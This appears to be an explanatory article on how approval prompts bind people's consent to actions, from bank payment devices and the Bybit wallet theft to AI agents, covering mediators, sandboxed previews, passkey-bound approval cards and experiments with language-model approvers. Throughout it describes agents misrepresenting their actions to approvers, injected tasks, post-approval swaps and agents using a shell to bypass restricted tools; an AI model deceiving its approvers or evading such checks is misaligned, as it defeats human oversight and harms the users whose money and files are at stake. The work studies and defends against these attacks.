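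People do not always check the payment details that a trusted device shows them. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the customer type the amount and the account number into the device, a principle they call "what you enter is what you sign". The bank receives the details exactly as the customer entered them, so the customer has nothing to verify afterwards. This requires more typing for every payment, and it would make delegating to an assistant rather pointless, because the bookkeeper would be entering the payment by hand.

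Dynamic linking doesn't require a separate device, and many banks use a phone app instead. The app is more convenient and gives the same protection as long as the adversary controls only the office computer. If the customer also orders the payment on the phone, an adversary who compromises the phone could control both the order and the display. The customer then depends on the phone's operating system to isolate the app that approves payments from the one that orders them. A separate device with no other programs on it is easier to trust.

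### Hardware wallets and the Bybit theft

A hardware wallet applies the same idea to cryptocurrency. It is a small device that holds the secret key controlling its owner's money. A computer or phone prepares a transaction and sends it to the device, which shows it on its own screen and signs only when the owner presses a button. In Weng's description, transaction details travel from a protected chip to the screen without passing through software that an adversary might have altered. No bank is involved, so refusing to sign is usually the owner's last chance to stop the transaction.

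For a simple transfer, the device shows an amount and the recipient's address, and the owner can compare both with what they expected. Many transactions on networks such as Ethereum instead call a smart contract, a program stored on the network that can hold and move money. Such a transaction carries a string of data whose meaning depends on the program that receives it. A device that can't interpret the data may show the raw data or a digest of it.

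A digest is a short fingerprint of the data, typically 64 letters and digits long. Changing anything in the transaction changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second transaction with the same one. The digest therefore ties the owner's approval to one transaction almost perfectly, but it doesn't show the owner where the money is going. Wallet users call approving a transaction this way "blind signing". The owner can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one, so the confirmation step adds no security, even though the display is truthful and independent of the proposer.

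A digest is useful if the owner can compare it with one calculated from the intended transaction on a second computer that the adversary doesn't control. If the device shows a different digest, the owner knows that the transaction is different, though not how. This check takes time and some technical skill, so it probably suits a company moving millions better than a person buying a concert ticket.

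The theft from Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, showed the danger of blind signing. On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff thought they were making a routine transfer of ether, Ethereum's currency, from a wallet kept offline for security. The wallet used software from a company called Safe and required several people to sign. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, wrote on social media that day that all the signers saw the correct destination address and Safe's genuine web address on the screen, but the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet.

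That change gave the thieves control of the wallet, and they emptied it of more than 400,000 ether. *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (Federal Bureau of Investigation, 2025) put the loss at about 1.5 billion dollars.

| What the signers saw on the computer | What they authorised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer to the correct Bybit address | A change to the program controlling the wallet | The thieves took control of the wallet and emptied it |

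Binding worked as designed in this case, because the network executed exactly the message that the signers had signed. The cryptography and the secret keys also worked. But the adversary controlled the screen that showed the readable description, and the signers' hardware devices did not show an equally readable account of the real transaction for comparison.

The case also shows that extra signers add little security if they all rely on the same display. Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen key. If three signers would each independently notice a problem in a suspicious transaction half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But if the screen shows all three a transaction with nothing suspicious in it, none of them has anything to notice, and adding more signers doesn't help. A single signer who had checked the digest on a separate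 computer would have added more protection, because the digest for the transfer on the screen would not have matched the one for the transaction awaiting approval.

Weng argues that wallets differ from AI agents because transaction data are "human-meaningful after light decoding". That is true of a transfer between two people, but the Bybit transaction needed much more decoding. A device would have had to recognise the shared wallet, unpack the instruction inside the transaction and show that this instruction would replace the program controlling the wallet.

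Wallet makers have been developing displays of this kind, which they call "clear signing". Ledger, a French manufacturer, had already proposed a common format, ERC-7730, in 2024. For each smart contract, someone writes a file that specifies how wallets should describe the contract's functions in words. The owner might then read "Swap 1 ether for at least 2,500 dollars" instead of a string of code. After the theft, Ledger introduced a service for shared wallets that shows transactions in readable form on the device. OpenZeppelin, a security company, released a tool that recalculates the digests of Safe transactions so that signers can compare them with what their devices show.

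Clear signing relies on whoever writes the file that describes a smart contract. The contract's developer is the natural person to write it because they know best what the contract does, but a dishonest developer could describe a theft as a purchase. The owner would then be relying on the proposer's description again, this time on a screen they have learned to trust. The format therefore protects owners only if someone independent reviews the files and wallets accept only files that have passed. Ledger set up a public registry for this purpose. If a contract has no file, the owner must still either sign blind or not sign.

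### Correct displays and deceived payers

In the last row of the transfer table, the invoice looks like the printing firm's but lists a stranger's account number. The device correctly shows that same number, so the two match, and the money goes to the stranger even though every mechanism has worked.

Fraud of this kind is common. Banks call it authorised push payment fraud, because the customer authorises the payment and pushes the money out of the account. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2025*, UK Finance (2025), the trade association of British banks, counted about 186,000 cases in 2024, with losses of 450.7 million pounds, or roughly 2,400 pounds per case. Cases fell by a fifth from the year before, but losses fell by only about 2%.

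Companies lose far more per case. The Federal Bureau of Investigation's *Internet Crime Report 2024* records 21,442 complaints about business email compromise, in which a message that appears to come from a supplier or manager leads an employee to pay a criminal. Reported losses were about $2.77 billion, or roughly $129,000 per complaint. These figures depend on victims reporting the crime, and not every complaint involves an employee who approved a correctly displayed payment. Still, the losses are large enough to show that a serious problem remains even when the display is reliable.

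A payer can't tell from an account number who owns the account, but the payer's bank can ask the receiving bank whether the name and number belong together. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this check since October 2025, and British banks introduced a similar one earlier. In the example, the bookkeeper would see a warning that the account does not belong to the printing firm. The warning comes from the banks' records, so whoever wrote the invoice can't remove it.

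A name check helps only when the payer is wrong about who owns the account. Many victims know the name of the person they are paying but are wrong about the reason. Someone who sends savings to a supposed investment adviser, or lends money to a person they met online, will see a matching name and a correct amount. The payment order contains no information about whether the investment exists, so no display computed from it can reveal that it doesn't. The bookkeeper is in a better position, because calling the printing firm on a number from an old invoice, rather than the false one, would be enough to get the true account number.

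## Can an AI agent's action be displayed without relying on the agent?

A payment order is easy to display because only a few facts in it matter, and the bank already holds them as data. An AI agent's action can be much harder to display. Even if trusted software, not the agent, writes the approval text, the software may have to describe a computer command whose effect is not clear from reading it.

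Coding agents and many office assistants do much of their work through a shell, a program that takes typed commands and can start almost any other program on the computer. Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant proposes installing an add-on for the accounting software, and the approval prompt shows "python3 setup.py". This command runs the Python code in a file called setup.py, which might install the add-on, delete the company's accounts, or do both. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give this command as an example of a prompt that looks routine, although approving it authorises any code the file contains.

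Even if the prompt shows the exact command that will run, the bookkeeper is in much the same position as a wallet owner who signs a transaction without being able to tell what it does.

### The same command with different effects

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. In another 80 or so, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Like Hapuarachchi's counts of public reports, these numbers are a poor guide to how often approvals fail.

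The agents usually detected no more than their users did. Of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% described the agent carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem using the command "make clean && make", which programmers run to remove old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it also deletes the source code and the project's history, because a configuration file there defines "clean" differently. An approver who sees only the command cannot tell the two projects apart.

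To measure this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command does hidden damage, and paired each with a twin that has the same request and command but a harmless effect. Approvers that judged only text tended to block both members of a pair or neither. One safety model blocked 8.8% of the harmful commands and 8.8% of the harmless twins. In the earlier notation, h equals q, even though the approver read the real command rather than the agent's description of it.

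### Consent Integrity

Weng adapts "what you see is what you sign" to AI agents and calls the result Consent Integrity. A system has this property if it meets four conditions for every consequential action. Weng's prototype implements only some of the parts needed to meet these conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | In Weng's prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | A trusted mediator computes what the approver sees from the action itself | Built, on the assumption that the mediator sees every action |
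| Faithfulness | The display includes every fact about the action that matters for security | Built, as far as the analysis reaches |
| Trusted path | The agent can neither draw on the display, nor cover it, nor answer the prompt | Assumed |
| Binding | No other action executes under the approval | Built, on the assumption that no action bypasses the mediator |

The first two conditions, truthful rendering and faithfulness, are easy to confuse. A mediator that copies "python3 setup.py" onto the screen satisfies truthful rendering, because the text comes from the real action, but it fails on faithfulness if the script deletes files and the prompt doesn't mention it. According to Weng, a display must show whether the action sends data over the network and to whom, runs downloaded code, reads passwords or keys, destroys anything irreversibly, gains extra privileges, or writes outside the agent's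 assigned folder.

No software can meet the second condition completely. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine in advance how every program will behave, and in practice analysis software fails on much simpler cases than those in his proof.

Weng therefore defines a weaker version that engineers could achieve. The display must include every relevant fact that the analyser can reliably extract, and if the analyser can't classify something, the display must mark it as uninspectable or high-risk. This is meant to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which an approved action runs and has a security-relevant effect, but the mediator neither displayed that effect nor issued a warning. The bookkeeper may see a warning that setup.py can't be inspected, but will never see a dangerous script presented as safe.

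This standard is honest but can be unhelpful. If most harmless scripts also produce a warning that the software can't explain them, the warning gives the bookkeeper no reason to refuse.

### How the mediator handles "python3 setup.py"

The mediator first has to intercept the command, so Weng's design confines the agent and routes all its shell commands, network connections, file changes and tool calls through the mediator.

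The analyser then removes padding from the command, decodes any encoded text, and looks for the dangerous facts on the list. Since this command runs a script, the analyser also opens setup.py and examines it in the same way. It clears the script only if the code stays within a limited set of operations. If the code contacts the network or writes outside the assigned folder, the prompt shows that. If the analyser can't determine what the code might do, the prompt marks the script as uninspectable.

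The mediator also tracks where files came from. If the agent wrote setup.py itself, the mediator analysed the file when it was written and can reuse the result, so an agent that writes a harmless script and runs it needn't trigger a prompt. If the file came from the internet, the display shows the action as running downloaded code. Programs that the agent builds on the same computer count as inspectable. This last rule is fairly lenient, because building a program often pulls in other people's components, which the mediator doesn't check individually.

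The approver sees the resulting list of facts, with the agent's description labelled as untrusted. Weng's mediator prompts the approver only if it detects a danger or can't inspect the action, and lets everything else run. Finally, the mediator computes a digest of the approved action and refuses to execute any action whose digest differs. For a command like this, the digest should cover the contents of the script as well as the command, as OpenClaw's approvals do.

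Weng wrote the analyser, file tracking, display text and digest check in about 500 lines of Python. The agent's confinement and the trusted path are specified but not built. Weng tested the prototype with a stand-in program that describes one action and attempts another, not with a commercial agent. The results therefore concern how well software can explain commands, and don't establish whether a capable agent could get around the mediator.

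### Two tests and one list of trusted tools

On Weng's own 22 harmful cases, the mediator explained 17 and marked the other five as uninspectable. It refused all three attempts to swap the action after approval. Weng warns against relying on these results because the same person wrote the analyser and the cases. An earlier version of the analyser had a perfect score on its own cases but missed common abuses.

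Two public catalogues provided a harder test. GTFOBins documents ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, and Weng turned its entries into 1,330 commands. The other catalogue, tldr-pages, contains 28,798 examples of the normal use of 6,503 tools.

| The mediator's response | Documented abuses | Normal commands |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
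| Let it pass without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The mediator raised a prompt for 90.0% of the abuses and 95.9% of the normal commands, so a prompt is not a sign that a command is harmful. The "uninspectable" label is also more common on normal commands than on abuses. Only the specific warnings help distinguish the two. They are more than three times as common among abuses as among normal commands, and some of the normal commands that triggered them do delete files or use special privileges.

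Both catalogues give a rough picture of real use. Each example counts once, however often people run it, and a coding agent probably uses a few dozen common tools repeatedly, so the burden in practice could be well below 87.0%. The 10.0% may be too optimistic for a deliberate attacker, who can choose an abuse that passes. But most of the 133 silent passes were minor. In 85, the command wrote to a temporary folder, in 19 it wrote a file that would become dangerous only when something used it later, and in eight it did something basic such as creating a folder. The remaining 21 were real misses, in which the analyser cleared a harmful use of an otherwise harmless tool.

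Both headline figures come from the same list of trusted tools. The mediator lets a tool on the list run without a prompt unless the analyser finds a danger, and every command that passed silently used a tool on the list. The mediator marks a command as uninspectable if it doesn't know the tool, and this alone accounts for 83.4% of the normal commands. If Weng adds a tool to the list, its everyday uses stop triggering prompts, but so do any abuses that the analyser doesn't recognise. Removing a tool has the opposite effect. With an empty list, nothing would pass silently, and the user would have to approve practically every command, which leads to approval fatigue.

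Weng reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0% by adding checks to the analyser, including ones for writing outside the assigned folder and for reading passwords with any tool. But an analyser finds only the dangers its author thought of, and many tools have harmful uses that closely resemble their harmless ones. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines commands and files before they run can be set at different points on the trade-off but can't avoid it. Some agent products face the same choice. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* includes part of the company's own list for its coding agent, Codex. The list lets commands for viewing code changes on GitHub run without approval.

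### Running the command before asking

One possible solution is to run the command where it can do no lasting harm and show the approver what happened. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed, which passwords or keys it read and which connections it attempted. The approver, an AI model in these experiments, reads a summary that is typically less than a kilobyte. Caper keeps the changes if the approver accepts them and restores the snapshot if it refuses. This also provides binding, because the command runs only once and the approver judges the changes that will take effect.

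On the paired tasks, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous cases and blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins. In the earlier notation, h is at most about 0.16 and q is 0.99. Without the summary, the same AI approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model to predict the effects from the command and the files it refers to, which is close to what Weng's analyser does. Harmful outcomes were about as rare with predicted effects (3.9%) as with observed effects (7.8%), but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Reading the files seems to have made the approver cautious about everything, whereas it could tell harmful cases from harmless ones when it had a record of what happened.

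The method works only for effects that software can undo. A bank transfer or an email to a customer can't be undone, so Caper reports attempted connections without letting them through. A script might also behave differently on another day, or detect that it is running in a test environment. Wu and colleagues' test sets contain no attacker who adapts to Caper in this way.

Other designs also show the user an action's effects, but differ in when they ask for approval. Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS keeps the agent's file changes provisional until the user has reviewed a list of everything added, changed, renamed or deleted. The agent can't make the changes permanent itself. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

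*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a shell that tracks where data came from and who may receive it. The shell applies file changes automatically if they follow the rules, and otherwise shows the user the affected files. The user must accept or refuse all of a command's file changes together, because applying only some of them could leave the files inconsistent. The shell stops forbidden network requests before they leave the computer, and the agent can then ask for permission to try again.

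Kim and colleagues compared this shell with a permissive sandbox that requires approval for every action it can't guarantee is safe. Their shell needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a set of command-line tasks, but the agent's completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower.

### Narrow tools

The bookkeeper's original request doesn't need a shell. If the assistant can pay invoices only through a tool that accepts a payee, an account number, an amount and a reference, trusted software can display all four, which together determine what the payment does. The situation is then the same as with the bank's code-generating device.

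Kodathala and colleagues set out rules for such displays. Each tool declares the arguments it accepts and their types, and their gateway rejects a call that contains anything else. A call can have at most one amount and one currency. The title of the approval card lists every recipient, so the agent can't hide a second recipient in a less visible field. Argument names that the agent chose appear in a separate section, where they can't be mistaken for the gateway's own labels. The agent's explanation stays collapsed under a label that marks it as untrusted. If a tool hasn't declared its arguments, the gateway always asks for approval.

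Checking argument types before the approver sees a tool call also prevents some confusion. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing AI models, a call to a native tool with invalid arguments fails before it reaches any approver, according to the institute's *Tool Approval*.

A tool is narrow in the useful sense if a person can tell from the values of its arguments what it will do. Typed arguments alone don't guarantee this. An example tool in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's current specification, takes two text arguments, a region and a database query. The query could look up one invoice or delete all of them, so an approver would have to understand the query language, just as with a shell command. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway has the same problem with shell commands that contain program code, which it flags as risky without trying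 to explain.

The display also has to show the right fields. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties an approval to the merchant's identifier, but Kodathala and colleagues found that the protocol's sample approval card shows a name the merchant chose. Two payees can therefore look identical to the customer. The weakness is in the sample, not the signed approval, and the protocol already calls for a trusted display.

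A company also has to trust the tool, because even a perfect display of the arguments passed to it doesn't show what else the tool does with the bank account.

The main drawback of narrow tools is that somebody has to build one for each kind of task, while a shell can do almost anything. An agent that has both can use the shell to get around the narrow tools' restrictions, which happened in 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic calls attempts to restrict the arguments of shell commands "fragile" and suggests a narrower tool for fetching web pages from approved sites. Anthropic adds that an agent with shell access can still reach other sites, so the narrow tool protects the user only if something else restricts the shell.

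### What the protocol and current products show

The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show the user a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent data from being sent out by accident or through trickery. The specification uses "SHOULD" for this recommendation and "MUST" for requirements. Model Context Protocol (2024), an early version, already contained the same recommendation. Each application designs its own approval screen, so one that shows only the agent's description can still comply with the protocol without following the recommendation.

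Tools can also request confirmation while they are running, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026). The tool's server writes the question. Kodathala and colleagues tested this feature with payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts. The user's application received the same question for both, and both payments went ahead after the answer "accept". The specification directs sensitive requests to a different mode, which the test did not cover.

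Servers can now also supply entire interactive screens. According to the release candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), any action a user starts on such a screen goes through the same consent process as a direct tool call. The application can therefore still show the real arguments, whatever the server's screen showed.

Claude Code shows the real command next to a description. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the description is "Run the test suite" and the command is "npm test". A user who distrusts the description can read the command, but it runs whatever the project has defined as its tests, so it is no clearer than "python3 setup.py". For some commands, Claude Code follows a rule much like Weng's. It runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking, and asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command. Anthropic's toolkit also gives developers the tool's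 name and actual input whenever a call needs approval, which is enough to build an independent display into their own applications.

In one setting, OpenAI's Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe. For tools from outside services, however, Codex may ask for approval if a tool's own labels list side effects, and always asks if they mark it as destructive, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A falsely labeled tool could presumably avoid the approval request. The Model Context Protocol requires applications to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

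Some users want more explanation than the command provides. In *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complains of "approving opaque one-liners" and asks for an explanation of what each part of a command does and why the agent proposes to run it. For now, the user asks the agent in the chat. Preloop's approval product, described in *Per-Tool Justification*, can require agents to give a reason, which it shows to the reviewer. A reason can help, and software can't compute it from the action, but it should be labeled as the agent's own description.

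Developers who build agents with general-purpose toolkits have to do most of this work themselves. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten such toolkits and agents and found that all of those with structured arguments leave the display to the developer. Only OpenClaw came with an approval card that reveals invisible characters and limits the length of the text. They could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them somebody could change what would execute after the approver had accepted.

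## How much does an independent display change what gets approved?

In October 2026 Kodathala and colleagues published an experiment that varied the display, the binding and the approver's device separately to show the effect of each. They start from a comparison with logging in. Many websites ask for a second factor, such as a code from the user's phone, because a thief who has the password usually doesn't have the phone. Designers of AI agents often treat an approval prompt as a second factor too. Kodathala and colleagues argue that it is one only if both compromising the agent is not enough to produce an approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that executes.

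A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window fails both conditions. A one-time code that the user copies from a phone into the chat fails the second, because the agent can use the code to approve a different action.

### One email on two displays

Suppose a user asks an agent to email a weekly report to their boss, but an adversary controls the agent and has it request a blind copy to a stranger as well. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway, which mediates between the agent and its tools, handles such a request in several steps.

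The gateway first turns the request into a record with a fixed format that lists the tool, the kind of action, every argument and its type, every recipient, the user, the session and when the request expires. The same action should always produce the same digest, but people can write the same email address or file path in several ways, so the gateway puts addresses in lower case and writes file paths in full. It then computes a digest of the record and consults its policy, which can allow the action, refuse it or require approval.

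If the policy requires approval, the agent receives only a reference number. The user opens a page that the gateway sends straight to their phone, and sees a card computed from the record. To accept, the user unlocks a passkey, which is a secret key stored on the phone. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard behind passkeys, a server sends the phone a challenge and the phone signs it. In an ordinary login the challenge is just a random number. The gateway computes it from the action instead:

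challenge = H(fixed label, digest of the record, reference number, one-time number, digest of any standing permission)

H is the digest function. The signature is therefore valid only for this email, much as the bank's code was valid only for one amount and one account. The gateway then executes its stored record, only once. If the agent resends its arguments and they differ from the stored ones, nothing runs. These steps add a few milliseconds, so almost all the delay is the time the user takes to read the card. The user still has to trust the gateway, which is about 5,600 lines of code.

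Kodathala and colleagues asked 15 language models to approve or refuse an agent's request to send an email. The agent described the action as sending the report to the boss with the subject "Weekly report", which was true but left out a blind-copied recipient. All 15 models accepted the request when they saw this description, but refused it when they saw the independent display, a card that listed both recipients in its title and noted that there were two.

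Kodathala and colleagues call the gateway "deliberately conventional" and use it mainly as a baseline for measuring weaker designs. They also catalogued twelve attacks on the approval process. Most of the attacks that worked against existing designs made the display misleading.

### What binding, the card and the phone each contribute

The experiment used simulated approvers instead of people, and its results need to be interpreted in light of the fixed rules they followed. One approver compared the whole card with what the task called for and never made a mistake. Another read only the prominent fields and missed changes at assumed rates, such as a fifth of the time when two email addresses differed only before the @ sign. A third approver believed any text from the agent that appeared on the screen.

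| Change to the system | Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding added, against changes made after approval | Reads the prominent fields | 100% | 0% |
| Card added beside the agent's false description | Compares the card with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Card added beside the agent's false description | Believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
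| Card replaces the agent's false description | Believes the agent's text | 54% | 5% |

The first row covers four cases in which the approver saw accurate information when approving. In one, the approver accepted a single $80 payment, and it went out twice. In another, the approver agreed to "similar" status emails, and a later one went to a new recipient. In the third, the arguments changed after approval, and in the fourth, the action affected a different file. All four attacks succeeded every time without binding, and none succeeded against the full gateway.

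This result follows almost from logic alone, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. If an approval doesn't name an action, an adversary can use it for any action, however carefully the approver read the screen. Binding each approval to a specific action prevents this for every kind of approver, including a careless one, and adds little overhead.

Some released products lack this protection. In Kumar's tests (*Loopjacking*, 2026), an administrator's account approved a mock transfer of 20 units to an approved vendor, but Agno AgentOS, a system for running agents, executed a transfer of 2,000 units to a different destination. Kumar reproduced this in seven releases, and Kodathala and colleagues found the same fault in a later one. LangGraph Agent Server, a similar product, also executed the larger transfer, but only under settings that let somebody other than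 the approver edit a pending request. OpenClaw displayed only part of a command but executed all of it, a different fault that has since been fixed. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents refused the altered action. Kumar chose the products to cover different designs, so the tests don't show how common the problem is.

The display matters because binding can't help if the approver accepts the wrong action. Kodathala and colleagues tested this by replaying 609 combinations of a user's task and an injected one from *AgentDojo* (2024), a collection of 97 tasks and 629 security tests for AI agents. The combinations covered office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each time, the agent claimed to be carrying out the next step of the user's task but requested the injected action. When the approver saw only this claim, the attack succeeded in an average of 54% of combinations, with rates of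 30% for travel and 80% for chat.

The 3% that remained with the card were all actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page, so the card stopped every attack that it displayed to this approver. This is the best result a card could achieve, because an approver who compares everything perfectly will always catch a wrong action on a correct display. The approver who reads only the prominent fields is somewhat closer to a real person. In a separate scripted test with a false description, attacks on that approver succeeded 100% of the time without the card and 10% with it, though the 10% depends on the assumed error rates.

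The third row of the table matters most to designers. The screen showed both the true action and the agent's false account of it, and an approver who relied on that account was no safer than before. Removing the agent's text, instead of collapsing it under a warning label, cut the attack success rate to 5%, but it also hides the agent's reasons from the user.

Shortening the card carries a different risk. Kodathala and colleagues tested a display that showed only the payee and the amount, similar to the bank's code-generating device. When the agent described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks got past the approver who reads the prominent fields, compared with 6% with the full card. The harmful part of an email may be an extra recipient or a sentence in the text, and the short display shows neither. For payments, the short display was nearly as good as the full one. Even when the agent lied,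 only 1% of attacks on the banking tasks got past the approver who never errs.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with working agents in a web browser. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to save a transfer as a draft. An ordinary prompt read "Save draft", but accepting it sent 5,000 to a stranger. Across all scenarios, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step and 72% with a prompt whose wording the web page could influence. That prompt interrupted the user for almost no gain in security, as expected from the cheap talk argument. With a card that the browser computed from the real action, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of their legitimate tasks, about as many as with no approval step.

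That second study also used simulated approvers, and its rules favoured the card because the approver who saw it always refused actions that the software marked as high-risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software flagged or blocked every attack, but not whether a person would have heeded the warning.

Evidence from people suggests a smaller effect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a short description and 43.3% when they saw the exact action, although many of those requests were unsafe only because of earlier steps.

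The phone made no measurable difference. Kodathala and colleagues compared the full gateway with a version that displayed the same card on the agent's own computer and used no signature. The two gave identical results on all the *AgentDojo* tasks and in 137 of 140 combinations of scripted scenario and approver. The other three differed only because the phone version let the user tick "allow similar" and the computer version didn't.

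That tick box reduced the success rate of emails to a new recipient from 20% to 0% for the approver who reads the prominent fields, because the standing permission covered only the old recipient and the gateway rejected emails to anyone else. But for a careless approver, who accepts 30% of requests without reading them, it raised the success rate of attacks from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approved later requests.

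A second device can still be useful. The experiments let the adversary control the agent but never the computer's screen, so the card on the computer was accurate by assumption. Under the same assumption, the bookkeeper's bank could do without its code-generating device. A company has good reason to put the card on a separate device if it thinks malicious software might infect the agent's computer, or if it needs a signature it can show to an outsider.

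### Fifteen language models on the same requests

Some products already use language models as approvers, so Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies in that role for this part of the study. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. It saw the user's original request with either the agent's description, the card, or the card without the agent's text. Each model judged every request four times under each of these three conditions, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

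| | Agent's description | Independent card |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, all models | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless requests refused, all models | 0% | 16% |
| Lowest and highest model | 0% and 0% | 0% and 39% |

Every model caught far more attacks with the card. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest score on both displays, but it rose from 13% without the card to 90% with it, much higher than any model scored without the card.

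As with the suspicious web addresses, the attacks that the models caught with the description had left some trace in the text. With the card, they also caught every extra recipient, every substituted payee or file that the description concealed, and every harmful passage that it omitted. Most of the remaining misses were wrong values that looked plausible, such as an account number with two digits swapped. The card showed the number that the payment would use, but some models accepted it anyway.

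To avoid using real content, Kodathala and colleagues filled the body of each message or upload with a marker such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. This marker was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests on the card. One model wrote that the agent "sends a placeholder rather than the requested report.txt". Without those 88 refusals, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been 2% instead of 16%.

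Some of these refusals may not have been mistakes. If an agent really were about to send the boss a file containing only a placeholder, a good approver would stop it. The refusals do show that an approver who sees more also objects to more, and some of those objections will be unwelcome. The placeholder may also have inflated the number of attacks that the models caught, but not by much. Only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of harmful requests mentioned it, and if all 81 counted as misses, the detection rate would still be 92%.

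Whether the card is worth having could depend on whether the models refuse 16% or 2% of harmless requests. In the notation of the payment example, switching from the description to the card lowered h from 0.70 to 0.02 and q from 1 to 0.84. With one harmful request in a thousand, and the same losses and benefits as before, the gate is worth about 30 euros per request with the description and 90 with the card. With one in 10,000, the description is worth 3 euros and the card only 1.8, because the card's unnecessary refusals cost more than the additional attacks it stops would have. If the models refused just 2% of harmless requests, the card would be worth 8.8 euros and would again be the better choice.

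These values are rough. The harmless requests resembled attacks, so a model would probably refuse fewer everyday requests. The 30% detection rate with the description depends on adversaries leaving traces in the description, which a competent adversary would avoid.

Models differed widely in how often they refused harmless requests on the card. Gemini 4 Argon refused none of them and caught every attack. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro also caught every attack, but refused 36% of the harmless requests. A company that uses a model as an approver therefore needs to test the model on the company's everyday requests, with the real message bodies on the card.

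Unlike the simulated approver who believed the agent, the language models weren't misled by the agent's text when they also saw the card. Removing the text changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. This may not hold for every kind of request. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Follow-Up Effect* that some models approve requests because of a customer's claim even when it is labelled as unverified.

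### Three assumptions behind the proof

Experiments test only the attacks somebody thought to try, and each scripted agent in this study tried just one. So Kodathala and colleagues also modelled the gateway in Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of messages that would break a security protocol. In the model, the agent chooses every action and every word of its explanation, reads everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message.

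Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that no approval can execute an action twice, and that any action executed under an approval is exactly the one the user approved beforehand. The second result rests on three assumptions. When they removed each assumption in turn, Tamarin found an attack every time.

| Assumption | What the approver sees without it | What executes without it |
|---|---|---|
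| The user decides from the card and not from the agent's text | The agent's text, "send 5 to alice", beside the true details | A payment of 500 to the adversary |
| Only the phone's owner can register the first passkey for an account | Nothing | Whatever the agent requests, because the agent approves it with a passkey of its own |
| The page that asks for the signature shows the matching card | One action | A different pending action, with a valid signature from the user's phone |

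The first of these assumptions is about human behaviour, and no cryptography can guarantee it. The second is administrative, and the gateway addresses it by requiring a one-time token, delivered separately, before anyone can register a first passkey.

The third assumption shows that a passkey is weaker than it may look. The phone signs the challenge but doesn't display it, so the user depends on a web page to show the right card. The bank's code-generating device doesn't have this gap because it computes the code from the amount and account number it displays. The agent can't exploit the gap by itself because it doesn't control the gateway's page, but an adversary who took over the gateway's website could.

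*Binding Deterministic Rendering and Display Attestations to Human-Authorization Receipts* (Schrock, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, addresses the problem that a signature cannot prove what the screen showed. It proposes a fixed rule for turning each action into text, so that an auditor could later work out from the signed action what the screen should have shown. The software on the user's device would also sign a statement of what it displayed.

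An auditor could detect a false display if the device accurately recorded what it showed. But a malicious device could record the correct text and show the user something else, and Schrock says no digital record can rule this out. The remaining defences are in the hardware. Schrock mentions Android Protected Confirmation, a feature of some phones that draws the approval text through a protected path. This brings the phone closer to a bank device with its own screen.

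### Repeated requests and actions that need no approval

An adversary who fails once can try again, and in one scenario the agent sent up to 30 harmful requests in a single session. In every trial without limits, one of these requests got past the approver who reads the prominent fields. The gateway's default limits allow one pending card per session and six calls per minute, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With limits, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, depending on the settings.

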